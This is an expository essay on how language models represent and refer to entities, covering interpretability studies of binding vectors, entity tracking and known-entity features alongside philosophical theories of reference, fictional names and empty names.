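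Separate states can still have the same referent. Someone may know the names "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" without knowing that both refer to the same man. The inheritance view can easily explain this, because each name has its own chain of uses leading back to him. Teleosemantics can explain it too, if training selected both states for carrying information about him. On the structural view, each state needs enough associations of its own to single him out. A state for an invented director known only from one film wouldn't meet that condition, and neither would a state for a real person about whom the model had learned only one fact.

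## How does a model keep apart the entities mentioned in one text?

Suppose a user types, "My sister Ana lives in Lima and my brother Ben lives in Oslo." The model learned about Lima and Oslo in training, but almost certainly nothing about these two people. It has to connect Ana with Lima and Ben with Oslo to say later where each of them lives. Researchers call this binding. The weights don't change during a conversation, so the connection has to be in the activation vectors.

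### Binding vectors

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model binds entities by adding a mark to their vectors. For the text "Ana lives in Lima, Ben lives in Oslo", it would work like this:

1. At "Ana" and "Lima", the model adds vectors that mark both as part of the first pair.
2. At "Ben" and "Oslo", it adds vectors that mark both as part of the second pair.
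3. When a question mentions Ben, the model looks for the place whose mark matches Ben's, and finds "Oslo".

The marks are called binding vectors. If g(Lima) is the part of the activation vector that concerns Lima, and c(1) is the mark for a place in the first pair, then

h(Lima) = g(Lima) + c(1)
h(Oslo) = g(Oslo) + c(2)

If this is right, swapping the marks should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt tested this in LLaMA-30B with similar texts about two people and two countries. They estimated the difference c(2) − c(1) by averaging over 500 texts, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then added it to the vector for the first country and subtracted it from the vector for the second. In our example, the vector for Lima would become

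h(Lima) + c(2) − c(1) = g(Lima) + c(2)

and the model should now place Ben in Lima. The model's accuracy on the original text fell from 99% to 0% for the first person and from 100% to 3% for the second. Swapping the people's marks instead had the same effect. When the researchers swapped both, the effects cancelled and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

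The binding vectors that mark which person goes with which country seem to contain nothing about the people. In texts with three pairs, vectors taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about people and countries, compared with 88% for that task's own vectors and 33% by chance. All the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models in the study used binding vectors, but Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which binding used a different mechanism.

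### Longer lists

Later researchers found that the mark largely records the order in which a text introduces its pairs. Such a mark works well for two or three pairs but not for twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that the models combine three ways of retrieving an answer.

To find where Ben lives, the positional mechanism looks up the place in the second pair, because Ben is in the second pair. The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains "Ben". It can't answer "Who lives in Oslo?", because attention runs only backwards. "Oslo" comes after "Ben", so the vector for "Ben" contains nothing about Oslo. For such questions, models use a reflexive mechanism, which follows a pointer back to the word "Ben".

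In Gemma-2-2B, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end of a list of twenty groups, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. There it tended to point to a whole neighbourhood of groups rather than to one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues described the combination with a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

score(i) = w₁ · N(i; p, σ²) + w₂ · [i = l] + w₃ · [i = r]

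Here *p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms pick out. N is a bell curve centred on *p*, each bracket is 1 if the equation inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and the weights w set how much each mechanism counts. The formula's predictions matched the model's probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. Position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all groups as equally likely.

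The reflexive pointer leads to a word in the text, not directly to a person. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied a pointer into a text that didn't contain the word it pointed to, the model did not produce that word. When they instead copied the vector from one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, the model produced it.

### Looking back

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern behind this kind of retrieval, called a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information, such as "second drink". It stores one copy, the address, with the word it may need later, and the other, the pointer, where it has to answer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves what is stored there.

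Researchers tested how Llama-3-70B-Instruct keeps entities apart, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. In one story, the first drink is beer, the second is coffee, and the correct answer is "coffee". The researchers replaced the vector at the end of the prompt with one from another story, where tea was the first drink and the correct answer. When they did this between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The transferred vector must have contained an instruction to fetch the first drink, rather than the word "tea". After layer 56, the same replacement made the model answer "tea".

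The questions were about what a character believes a container holds, and the correct answer was "unknown" if the character had not seen it filled. The model used similar lookbacks when the story said that one character could see what the other was doing. So the model can track who believes what, as well as which drink is where, although none of the characters or drinks exist.

### Current and previous characters

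A single activation vector can also carry information about more than one entity. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes to recover the traits. After "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", the vector at the end contains Bob's trait in one direction, which the researchers call the current-entity slot, and Alice's in another, the prior-entity slot. Alice's information moves from the first slot to the second when the text starts describing Bob, so neither slot is tied to a particular character.

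The model uses the prior-entity slot only for some purposes. Changing Alice's information in the vectors for Bob's sentence affected the answer to "Who came after Alice?" but had almost no effect on whether the model said anyone in the list was tall. For that question, the model relied on the vectors for Alice's own sentence.

Bogdan and Lindsey also wrote sentences that bind two people to the same word, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", followed by a sentence that reverses the roles for drinks. They planned to use these to study how a model stores both facts at one word, but most models misread the sentences. When asked what Bob prepares, Qwen3-32B did little better than chance, though it did much better when the text gave each fact its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most successful models in the test, mostly answered correctly with the original sentences,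 but the researchers could not look inside them to see how.

### A grid of entities and relations

If a text says that Ana was born in Quito and lives in Lima, the model has to link both cities to her and represent which is her birthplace and which is her home. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B do this with something like a grid. One direction in activation space encodes which entity an attribute belongs to, and another encodes the relation. If the text introduces Ana first and mentions birthplaces before homes, Lima goes in the cell for entity 1 and relation 2.

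Dai and colleagues tested whether the models use the grid by giving them a text about where several people were born and now live, then a prompt of the form "Sean to Perm, Jose to". Perm is where Sean lives, so the correct continuation is where Jose lives. The model seems to take the relation from the example and the entity from the name, then retrieve the city from the cell for that pair. When the researchers shifted the relation number, the model became less likely to give the original answer and more likely to give the one in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy, but disturbing random directions had little effect.

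Relations with similar meanings also had similar positions, so the grid doesn't reflect order alone. Most of the texts were generated for the experiment, so it is less clear how well the grid applies to ordinary writing.

### Does a model update the boxes or work out their contents later?

Keeping track of entities is harder when they change. In a standard test, the model reads a description of what several boxes contain, then reads that objects are added, removed or moved, and must say what one box contains at the end. It could update its record of every box after each step, or keep the original record and work out the answer when it reaches the question.

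Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found evidence for the second method. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the end of the prompt identified whether an object was in the box the question was about with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Probes for which box each object was in, regardless of the question, stayed below 30% for objects in the text (chance is about 12%). The box's earlier contents also did not show up in earlier layers, where they should appear if the model processed the changes one by one. The information could still be present in a form that linear probes can't detect.

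In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) reached a similar conclusion by changing activations in four Gemma and Llama models. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and the text then swaps the contents. When asked about Box R, the models seem to switch from R's original mark to S's and retrieve the object with that mark, the sock. Replacing the vector at the end of the question had a stronger effect than replacing the one just after the swap. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the whole model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

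Other experiments found models that track changes step by step. Tang and colleagues report that Belinda Li and colleagues (2025) trained small models that combined successive rearrangements across their layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the box texts name every object, so the model can go back to the names. Othello-GPT also keeps a record of the board, and it has to predict a legal move after every move. In the box task, the model has to answer only about one box, at the end, so it would not use most of a complete record. Whether a model tracks changes or reconstructs them may therefore depend on what it has to predict along the way.

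Reconstruction can go wrong when a text removes an object from a box. CodeLlama-13B marks the object's name as removed without properly connecting the removal to that box. Tang and colleagues predicted three kinds of mistakes from this and tested each with 300 prompts. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out of their answer.

| What happens in the text | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
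|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never held it, then asks about the box with the hat | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one pill, then asks about the other box | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach, then puts it in another box and asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

The two pills are the most relevant example for reference. They are different objects of the same kind, but the mark attaches to the word "pill". When the model leaves out the second pill, it fails to keep apart two entities that the text clearly distinguishes.

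### What fine-tuning changed

The basic mechanism seems to come from pre-training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with versions fine-tuned on other tasks, using texts about seven boxes whose contents didn't change. Llama-7B answered 66% of the questions correctly. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, while one fine-tuned on conversations reached 67%.

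The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do the task on their own. The same heads gave 72–73% accuracy in the two arithmetic models, more than the whole original model achieved. Copying activations from these heads in the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its answers. Fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing mechanism but had also added to it, since the arithmetic models used about 175 heads for the task.

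Llama-7B is now an old and small model, but later studies have built on this result. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B works similarly when a text puts a new object in a box, although different attention heads carry out some of the steps. Oh and Demberg extended the finding to swaps. The 2024 result suggests that models can keep entities apart before anyone rewards them for true answers.

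### Files for people who may not exist

Linguists studied a similar problem long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Lauri Karttunen noted that a phrase such as "a sister" can introduce a discourse referent, his term for something that later sentences can refer back to. A speaker can follow "Ana has a sister" with "She lives in Lima", but after "Ana doesn't have a sister", the same sentence makes no sense if "she" is meant to be the sister. The continuation depends on what the text has introduced, so it works even in a novel where both Ana and her sister are invented.

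In the early 1980s, Irene Heim compared this to keeping a file. "A sister" opens a new card, and "she" adds information to a card that is already open. Hans Kamp developed a similar theory, in which a text builds up a list of variables and conditions on them. Dai and colleagues use this notation for a text about a table made in Australia and a brush designed in France:

[x, y; table(x), brush(y), manufactured_in(x, Australia), designed_in(y, France)]

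On Kamp's theory, this is true if *x* and *y* could stand for real things that meet all the conditions. Many tables might meet them, and the notation doesn't specify which one is meant. A discourse referent is therefore not yet a referent in the sense used so far.

Binding vectors work much like the numbers on Heim's cards. They keep the information about one individual together without identifying that individual, and they work equally well if no such individual exists. Feng and Steinhardt's texts combined names and countries from lists, so there was no real Alice for the model's state to refer to. The comparison isn't perfect, because Heim's file would have a separate card for each of the two pills. Researchers could test it further by checking whether "Ana doesn't have a sister" leads the model to create a binding vector for a sister.

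### Whose sister?

Suppose two users send the same model the message "My sister Ana lives in Lima." Each has a sister called Ana in Lima, but they are different women. A third user, who has no sister, sends the same message while writing a novel. The model computes the same activation vectors each time. If its state for Ana refers to the first user's sister in one conversation and the second user's in another, the difference can't come from the model's weights or training, which are the same in both.

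So training alone can't determine what such a state refers to. This is a more direct problem for the training-history view than Twin Earth is, because it involves only one model. The vectors carry information about Ana, and the model uses it to answer questions about her. A defender could say that only the user's words refer to Ana and these states don't, but it would be odd to say that while accepting that the Paris vector refers to Paris.

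A better reply is that training selected a general mechanism, and the conversation supplies the individual. Similarly, a cloakroom ticket stands for whichever coat someone hands in with it, although nobody had that coat in mind when they printed the ticket. Millikan's example of a chameleon matching a new background is similar. On this reply, the state for Ana is about the first user's sister because the mechanism's function is to keep track of whoever the text is about.

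It is less clear that this is the mechanism's function. Pre-training data includes novels as well as news, and binding helps the model predict both. Training may have selected the mechanism to keep a text's files separate, whether or not they are about real people. If so, something else has to connect the file to the sister, and the obvious candidate is the user's own use of "my sister Ana". This fits well with Koch's suggestion that a chatbot can inherit a referent from a user for the length of a chat.

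The structural view has more trouble, because many people called Ana live in Lima and the relations given in one sentence can't single out the right one. The model uses the grid that Dai and colleagues found, but the grid mainly matches the order in which the text introduces things, so nothing about the sister herself makes her entity 1.

A model's state could refer to something even when no user's words do. If a prompt contains an automatic sensor's message, such as "Pump 4 has stopped", the model's state for the pump could refer to that pump because the pump caused the message. It is also not always enough that the user's words refer. If a user has two pills in two boxes and the model marks both as removed, the model may have no state that is about one pill rather than the other.

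On Feng and Steinhardt's account, the vector at "Paris" in "My sister lives in Paris" would be the sum of two parts, one representing the city and one linking it to the sister. Training may help determine what the first part refers to, but which person the second part links to the city depends on who sent the message.

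## When a model is wrong about an entity, which entity is it wrong about?

Someone who thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Rome has a false belief about the Eiffel Tower, not a true belief about the Colosseum. A theory of reference has to explain why, so errors are a good test of the competing accounts. The model edited to place the tower in Rome is an easy case, because the main accounts agree that its state is still about the tower.

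Other errors are harder to assign to one entity. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a little-known technology entrepreneur. The model's most probable answer was "Elon Musk". Attributes such as having founded several technology companies fit both men, but training text connects these attributes with Musk far more often. The answer could be a mistake about Ganor, whom the model failed to identify, or a false claim about Musk, whom the prompt doesn't describe.

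### Whoever fits the facts

On the descriptive theory, a state refers to whatever best fits the facts stored with it. Philosophers developed the theory for names. In 1958 John Searle, who later devised the Chinese Room, defended a version in which a name refers to whatever fits enough of the descriptions that speakers associate with it. If some facts matter more than others, each candidate *x* gets the score

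score(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ · [fact i is true of x]

where wᵢ is the weight of fact *i*, and the bracket is 1 if the fact is true of *x* and 0 if it isn't. The state refers to the candidate with the highest score, perhaps only if that score is above some minimum. An error is then a stored fact that is false of the winner.

Luke, the logic student whose only belief about Peano is true of Gödel, is a problem for the descriptive theory. Saul Kripke's best-known objection blocks the reply that Luke simply knows too little, whereas a model has thousands of facts about a famous person. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and took the credit. Most people know nothing about Gödel except that he proved this theorem, so the descriptive theory implies that, in this case, they refer to Schmidt when they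 say "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they refer to Gödel and are wrong about him.

In this example, the whole community is wrong, not just one student. A model that learned everything people had written about the theorem would be wrong too, so more training text wouldn't help.

Not everyone shares Kripke's judgement. Edouard Machery and colleagues reported in 2004 that students in Hong Kong were more inclined than American students to say that the name refers to the man who did the work. A defender of the descriptive theory can also add a fact to the list, such as "is the person from whom people got the name 'Gödel'". This gives Kripke's result, but only because the added fact describes the history of the name.

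### Madagascar

Gareth Evans agreed with Kripke about Gödel but showed in 1973 that a chain of uses can lead to the wrong thing. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard it from sailors, misunderstood them and applied it to the island. He presumably intended to use the name as they did, which is all that Kripke's condition requires. The chain therefore leads back to the mainland, but the name now refers to the island.

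Evans's solution, which Koch adapts to models, was the dominant-source theory: a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. A thing is the source of information if dealings with it produced that information, even if the information is false. Travellers and map-makers got their information about "Madagascar" from the island, so the name came to refer to the island. In Kripke's example, people formed their beliefs by dealing with Gödel and his publications, so "Gödel" refers to him even though the main belief is true of Schmidt.

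*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* draws on Evans's later, 1982 account, which distinguishes producers of a naming practice from its consumers. Producers know the name's bearer, and their dealings with the bearer keep the practice up to date. Consumers take part in the practice without knowing the bearer, as everyone now does with the names of people who died long ago. A text-only model would be a consumer of every name it uses.

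The paper argues that this account may not need speakers' intentions, which would make it easier to apply to models. But Evans kept intentions mainly to deal with ambiguity, because when two people share a name, something has to determine which practice a speaker is taking part in.

### A glaciologist and a violinist

Suppose a model's training text mentions two women called Nora Veld, a glaciologist and a violinist, and the model merges them into a single state. The state stores 100 equally important facts, 70 from texts about the glaciologist and 30 from texts about the violinist. If all the texts are accurate, the state refers to the glaciologist on the descriptive theory, because 70 of the facts are true of her. It also refers to her on the dominant-source theory, because she is the source of those 70 facts. On both theories, if the model writes "Nora Veld won a violin competition", it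 is wrong about the glaciologist.

The theories give different results when the texts contain errors. Suppose the glaciologist took credit for her assistant's discoveries, so that 45 of the 70 facts are true only of the assistant, whom none of the texts mention.

| Person | Facts true of her | Facts that come from her |
|---|---|---|
| Glaciologist | 25 | 70 |
| Assistant | 45 | 0 |
| Violinist | 30 | 30 |

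The state now refers to the assistant on the descriptive theory and still refers to the glaciologist on the dominant-source theory. If the stored facts make up most of the relations that the structural view relies on, that view has the same problem as the descriptive theory. The dominant-source result is more plausible, since nobody who wrote the texts was writing about the assistant.

But supplying 70% of the facts doesn't automatically make the glaciologist the dominant source. Evans thought that information about many parts of a person's life could outweigh a larger amount about one part. If all 70 facts concern a single expedition, while the other 30 cover the violinist's childhood, career and marriage, the violinist might be dominant. It's also unclear what to count, since the violinist's 30 facts might appear in ten times as many articles and so have a greater effect on the model's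 weights.

On a simple chain theory, the percentage of facts that each chain supplied doesn't matter. Two chains lead into the stored state and both count, so the theory doesn't give the state a single referent. A particular output can still be about one person. If a user asks where the violinist Nora Veld trained and the model names the glaciologist's university, the answer is wrong about the violinist, because the user was asking about her.

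Teleosemantics has a different difficulty. Training kept both sets of facts because both helped the model predict text. If 70% of the insects that a frog's ancestors caught were flies and 30% were beetles, the frog's cells would presumably represent both as prey, and firing at a beetle would not be an error. By the same reasoning, the state might be about either woman, and the merger itself would not be an error. A defender of the theory could say the error lies in how the model uses the state. Using the violinist's facts to predict a text about the glaciologist makes the prediction worse, so training selects against that use.

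### Namesakes from the Mongol world

*When Names Cross Scripts* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models confuse historical people with similar or identical names. Its benchmark contains pairs of names from sources on the Mongol world. Some pairs are different names for one person, and others refer to different people, including two both called Oghul Qaimish. For each pair, a model had to choose between "same person", "different people" and "can't tell".

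Chen and Zhang asked each question with the names alone and again with both the names and evidence from historical sources, such as each person's dates, relatives and offices. They also asked it with the evidence alone. The table shows accuracy on the 108 questions they used in all three conditions.

| Model | Names alone | Evidence alone | Names and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32.4% | 87.0% | 100% |
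| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.5% | 80.6% | 99.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6% | 92.6% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.0% | 94.4% | 88.0% |

Seven of the questions involved nearly identical names, and every model scored 0 out of 7 on these when given only the names. With the evidence, four models answered all seven correctly, while Sol answered six correctly and gave no definite answer to the other. On five pairs of different people with exactly the same name, the five models together gave 0 correct answers out of 25 with only the names and 24 with the evidence.

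"Can't tell" counted as a miss, so the zeros don't mean that every model confused the people. In a larger set of 316 questions with names alone, Luna, Sol and Gemini were right every time they gave a definite answer, and Terra was wrong only four times. Declining to answer is reasonable when two names are identical and there is no other information. Qwen3-8B never declined, so its zero on identical names means that it treated each of the five pairs as one person.

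Qwen3-8B also made mistakes when it had enough evidence to avoid them. Given both names and evidence, it made 13 errors, each time treating two different people as one. It had answered ten of these questions correctly when given the evidence without the names. In four of the 13 cases, its written explanation mentioned conflicting details, such as different offices or dates, but it still answered that the names belonged to one person. Accuracy was 94.4% with evidence alone and 88.0% with names added, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

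The benchmark tests answers rather than internal states, so it can't show whether Qwen3-8B had merged two people, as in the Nora Veld example. The model might have had no information about either Oghul Qaimish and treated the shared name as one person. Researchers could check this by measuring whether its vectors for mentions of the two people form separate clusters, as Sakata and colleagues did for the two Georgias.

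### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can also make up facts about someone it has almost no information about. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that distinguish known names from unknown ones. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

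The researchers used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the last token of each name into features. For each feature, they calculated

s = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A feature for known entities has a high *s*, and one for unknown entities has a very negative *s*. The best features worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity feature was active at "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active at "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

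Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost every question about unknown entities, and in one example the model also declined a question about a well-known player. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect, but it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist. The features also affected how strongly attention heads in later layers attended to the name. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the heads that normally retrieve facts about a person attend less to the name, even when the model knew the person.

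Anthropic's researchers found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to say it can't answer seem to be active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress the first set. The model declines to say which sport Michael Batkin plays because his name is unfamiliar and doesn't activate the suppressing features. When the researchers artificially activated those features, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

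The mechanism can fail when a model recognizes a name but lacks the information to answer the question. For example, when asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the features for known entities were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. On any of the theories above, the model is wrong about Karpathy, because it has plenty of other information that comes from him and fits him.

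Training can also make such inventions more common. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that training a model on new facts about people changed how much it attended to their names. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, which suggests they depended on the phrasing as well as the person. To restore the model's attention to names, the paper proposes that late in training, developers add a small number of facts the model has already learned.

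### Does the model use these features?

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026), a later study, gives reason to doubt that the features found by Ferrando and colleagues normally control whether a model answers. Che and Li reproduced the main effect. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B, the model declined 79% of questions about unknown entities, up from 33%. But this pushed the feature far beyond its values on ordinary text. When they set it to a high value within its normal range, the share of questions declined rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

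They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied a feature's value from one question to the other. They measured the effect as a share of the normal difference between the two:

share = (change in refusal rate after copying) / (refusal rate for unknown entities − refusal rate for known entities)

Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into questions about known entities produced 12% of the normal difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value produced 5%. Neither effect was clearly different from zero. A direction that Che and Li calculated from the average difference between known and unknown entities in Llama 3.1 8B produced 89%. But copying this direction's value the other way, into questions about unknown entities, removed only 7% of the difference, so the model may have other ways of deciding not to answer. Che and Li also cite Galeone and colleagues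 (2026), who found that the direction that detects invented entities can differ from the one that makes a model decline.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on reference, they asked Gemma about the same thing under a common name and a rare one, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation "BFP4F". The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points and made the known-entity feature stronger. If the feature represented how much the model knew about the game, it should have been equally strong for both names, so it seems to respond at least partly to how familiar the name is. Copying the whole vector from the common name recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy, while copying only the feature recovered none.

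Ferrando and colleagues interpret these features as a form of self-knowledge. On that interpretation, a known-entity feature that activates when the model has no facts to retrieve misrepresents the model's knowledge, not the person. The invented birthday or film title that follows is a separate error, and it is less clear what that error is about.

### Wrong about someone, or about no one

Suppose two users ask a model when the basketball player Wilson Brown was born. One means a real minor-league player whom the training text never mentions, and the other has invented a player with that name. The model makes up the same date for both. As with the sisters called Ana, only the users' words could make the referents differ. On the inheritance view, the answer is wrong about the real player in the first conversation but not about anyone in the second.

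On the descriptive theory, both states refer to whoever best fits the invented facts. If the model adds a team and a height, some other player might happen to match all of these facts, and the theory would then imply that the model's claims were true of that player. Requiring a high minimum score makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The dominant-source theory avoids the problem. The model presumably based the date on patterns in texts about thousands of players, and since no single player is the dominant source, the state has no referent.

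A state can also be wrong without being wrong about a particular individual. If a frog's cells fire when nothing is there, they wrongly represent a fly, but there is no fly they are wrong about. Similarly, the state for Wilson Brown might represent that there is a player with that name and birthday. If no such player exists, the state is wrong but doesn't refer to anyone.

The known-entity and unknown-entity features don't separate obscure people from people who don't exist. Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by how many facts the model could recall, not by whether they existed. When they tested the features on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-entity features were active more often for these titles.

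### Sherlock Holmes and the planet Vulcan

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the names of fictional characters are meaningful although they have no bearers in the real world. A model presumably learns a state for Sherlock Holmes in the same way as it learns one for Paris, since associating Holmes with Baker Street and Dr Watson helps it predict a lot of text and so lowers the training loss. A state's usefulness for prediction is therefore not enough to show that it refers to something real.

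On the descriptive theory, the model's internal state for Sherlock Holmes has no referent, because no one fits the stories well enough. But the theory implies that if a Victorian detective had by chance done everything in the stories, the state would refer to him. Kripke rejected this result for the name "Sherlock Holmes", because Arthur Conan Doyle would not have been writing about that detective.

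Traced back, the chain of uses of the name "Holmes" ends with Doyle, who used it without naming anyone. Keith Donnellan, another founder of the causal theory, held in the 1970s that a name has no referent when its history ends this way. The dominant-source theory is harder to apply. Doyle partly based Holmes on Joseph Bell, a surgeon who taught him, so a little of the information comes from Bell. Most of it comes from Doyle's imagination, but the model's state is clearly not about Doyle.

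Some philosophers, including Kripke in later work, hold that fictional characters exist as abstract things that authors create by writing. A model's internal state for Holmes could then refer to the character. The model would be wrong about him if it wrote that the stories put his rooms in Paris, and it would make a different mistake if it treated him as a man who once lived in London. Texts about a real city such as Paris can be wrong, so it matters whether a state tracks the city or what people write about it. But the original stories largely settle what is true of Holmes, so a state may be able to refer to him just by tracking those stories.

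Some empty names come from science rather than fiction. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier predicted a planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 he proposed another planet, later called Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist. A model trained only on astronomy texts from before 1846 might have had a state for the planet beyond Uranus, and one trained on texts from the 1860s might have had a similar state for Vulcan. Both states would have developed from calculations and predictions that people took seriously. Researchers would need astronomical observations, not just the models, to learn that only the first state referred to a planet.

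Models can often correctly answer whether an entity is real, but Sutradhar and Roger measured those answers and did not look for an internal marker of fiction. The known-entity feature is unlikely to be such a marker, since a model can recall many facts about Holmes. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on the vectors of equally famous real and fictional people, then testing it on names from books and periods left out of its training data. If the probe classified those names correctly, they could move the Holmes vector to the "real" side and ask the model where Holmes is buried. A model that used the marker should become more likely to name a cemetery, while its answers about the plots of the stories should stay the same.

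## Does reference work differently inside the model than in language?

When a chatbot writes "Paris", it uses a public word. People use that word for the same city, correct each other's mistakes and defer to maps when they aren't sure. If two places share the name, a speaker's intentions can settle which one they mean. No community uses a model's activation vectors to communicate, corrects mistakes in their use or defers to experts about them, so a theory of reference designed for words may not apply to them.

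### Theories of words and theories of thoughts

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Jumbly Grindrod distinguishes mental metasemantic theories, which explain how states such as memories and perceptions get their content, from linguistic ones, which explain how words and sentences get theirs and what a speaker says by using them on a given occasion. Philosophers have mostly applied mental theories to language models. Grindrod thinks linguistic theories are the better choice, because the models' skill with language makes us wonder whether they mean anything, and linguistic theories explain what using a language requires.

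Grindrod also thinks the mental theories give a negative answer. Suppose developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would probably predict that language very well, so learning to predict text doesn't seem to give a model's states the function of tracking the world. Fine-tuning might, but he finds it odd that a fairly minor stage of training could give those states content when pre-training produces most of the impressive abilities.

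Neither argument is decisive. The states of a model trained on the artificial language would have nothing to refer to, but that doesn't show that the same training on English would also produce states that refer to nothing. A minor step can also change what something is, as when signing a contract makes it binding, even though drafting it took much more work.

Linguistic theories may seem to require minds too, since Paul Grice explained meaning by speakers' intentions. Grindrod, following Emma Borg, replies that people may need intentions to set up a convention, but not every time they follow it. Intentions also seem necessary to determine which meaning an ambiguous word has, but he mentions Michaelson's proposal that later events can determine this. If a model writes "Paris is lovely in spring" and then describes the Seine, the continuation might make "Paris" refer to the French city rather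 than the one in Texas.

Grindrod applies to models both Evans's account, on which a text-only model is a consumer of names, and Ruth Millikan's theory of words, which resembles her theory of internal states. Millikan holds that people keep reproducing a word because its effect on hearers is useful to both speakers and hearers. A new use has its meaning because it belongs to this lineage of uses, whatever the speaker is thinking. The ants' trail in the sand is outside the lineage because its shape is a coincidence. Grindrod thinks a model's words belong to it because pre-training makes the model sensitive to what led people to use each word. A model that looks only at the previous word would miss most of that information.

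This is an argument that a model's output is meaningful, and it could succeed even if none of the model's vectors referred to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière instead look for content in a model's internal states before considering its output, because they hold that words and other external symbols get their meaning from internal states that already have content.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, objects to the common picture of reference as a link between one item and one thing. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by what they do, such as accepting corrections and distinguishing it from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls this pattern of behavior a referential profile and thinks a model can have a derivative one, spread over many weights and activations. This explains how a vector could contribute to reference without naming anything.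 But a profile that fits two cities equally well doesn't determine which one it is about, and Rhee's account still relies on the history of human language use to connect the profile to the world.

### Which comes first, the word or the state?

A word could get its referent from the internal state that produces it, as many philosophers think spoken words get theirs from thoughts. Or the state could get its referent from the word, because the state developed during training to predict that word. The word and the state could also get their referents separately, and share one only because the same texts shaped both. These views give different answers about what each refers to when the word and the state don't match.

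Suppose a prompt reads "Lima, Paris, Lima, Paris, Lima," and the model continues with "Paris". Many models contain induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. The same heads would have produced "blorp" if the list had alternated between "Lima" and "blorp", so the state behind the output tracks only a pattern in the string.

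In another case, researchers replace a model's internal state representing Paris with the one representing Lyon, but leave the part that chooses the name unchanged. The model then writes, "Paris lies where the Saône meets the Rhône," which is true of Lyon, not Paris.

Suppose engineers drain a lake called Lake Tern, and local people give its name to a new reservoir. A model trained before the change writes, "Lake Tern is safe for swimming."

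| Case | Word gets its referent from the state | State gets its referent from the word | Separate sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied "Paris" | Neither refers to the city | Both refer to the city | The word refers to the city, the state at most to a pattern in the prompt |
| "Paris" written from a Lyon state | Both refer to Lyon | Both refer to Paris | The word refers to Paris, the state to Lyon |
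| Lake Tern | Both refer to the old lake | Both refer to the reservoir | The word refers to the reservoir, the state to the old lake |

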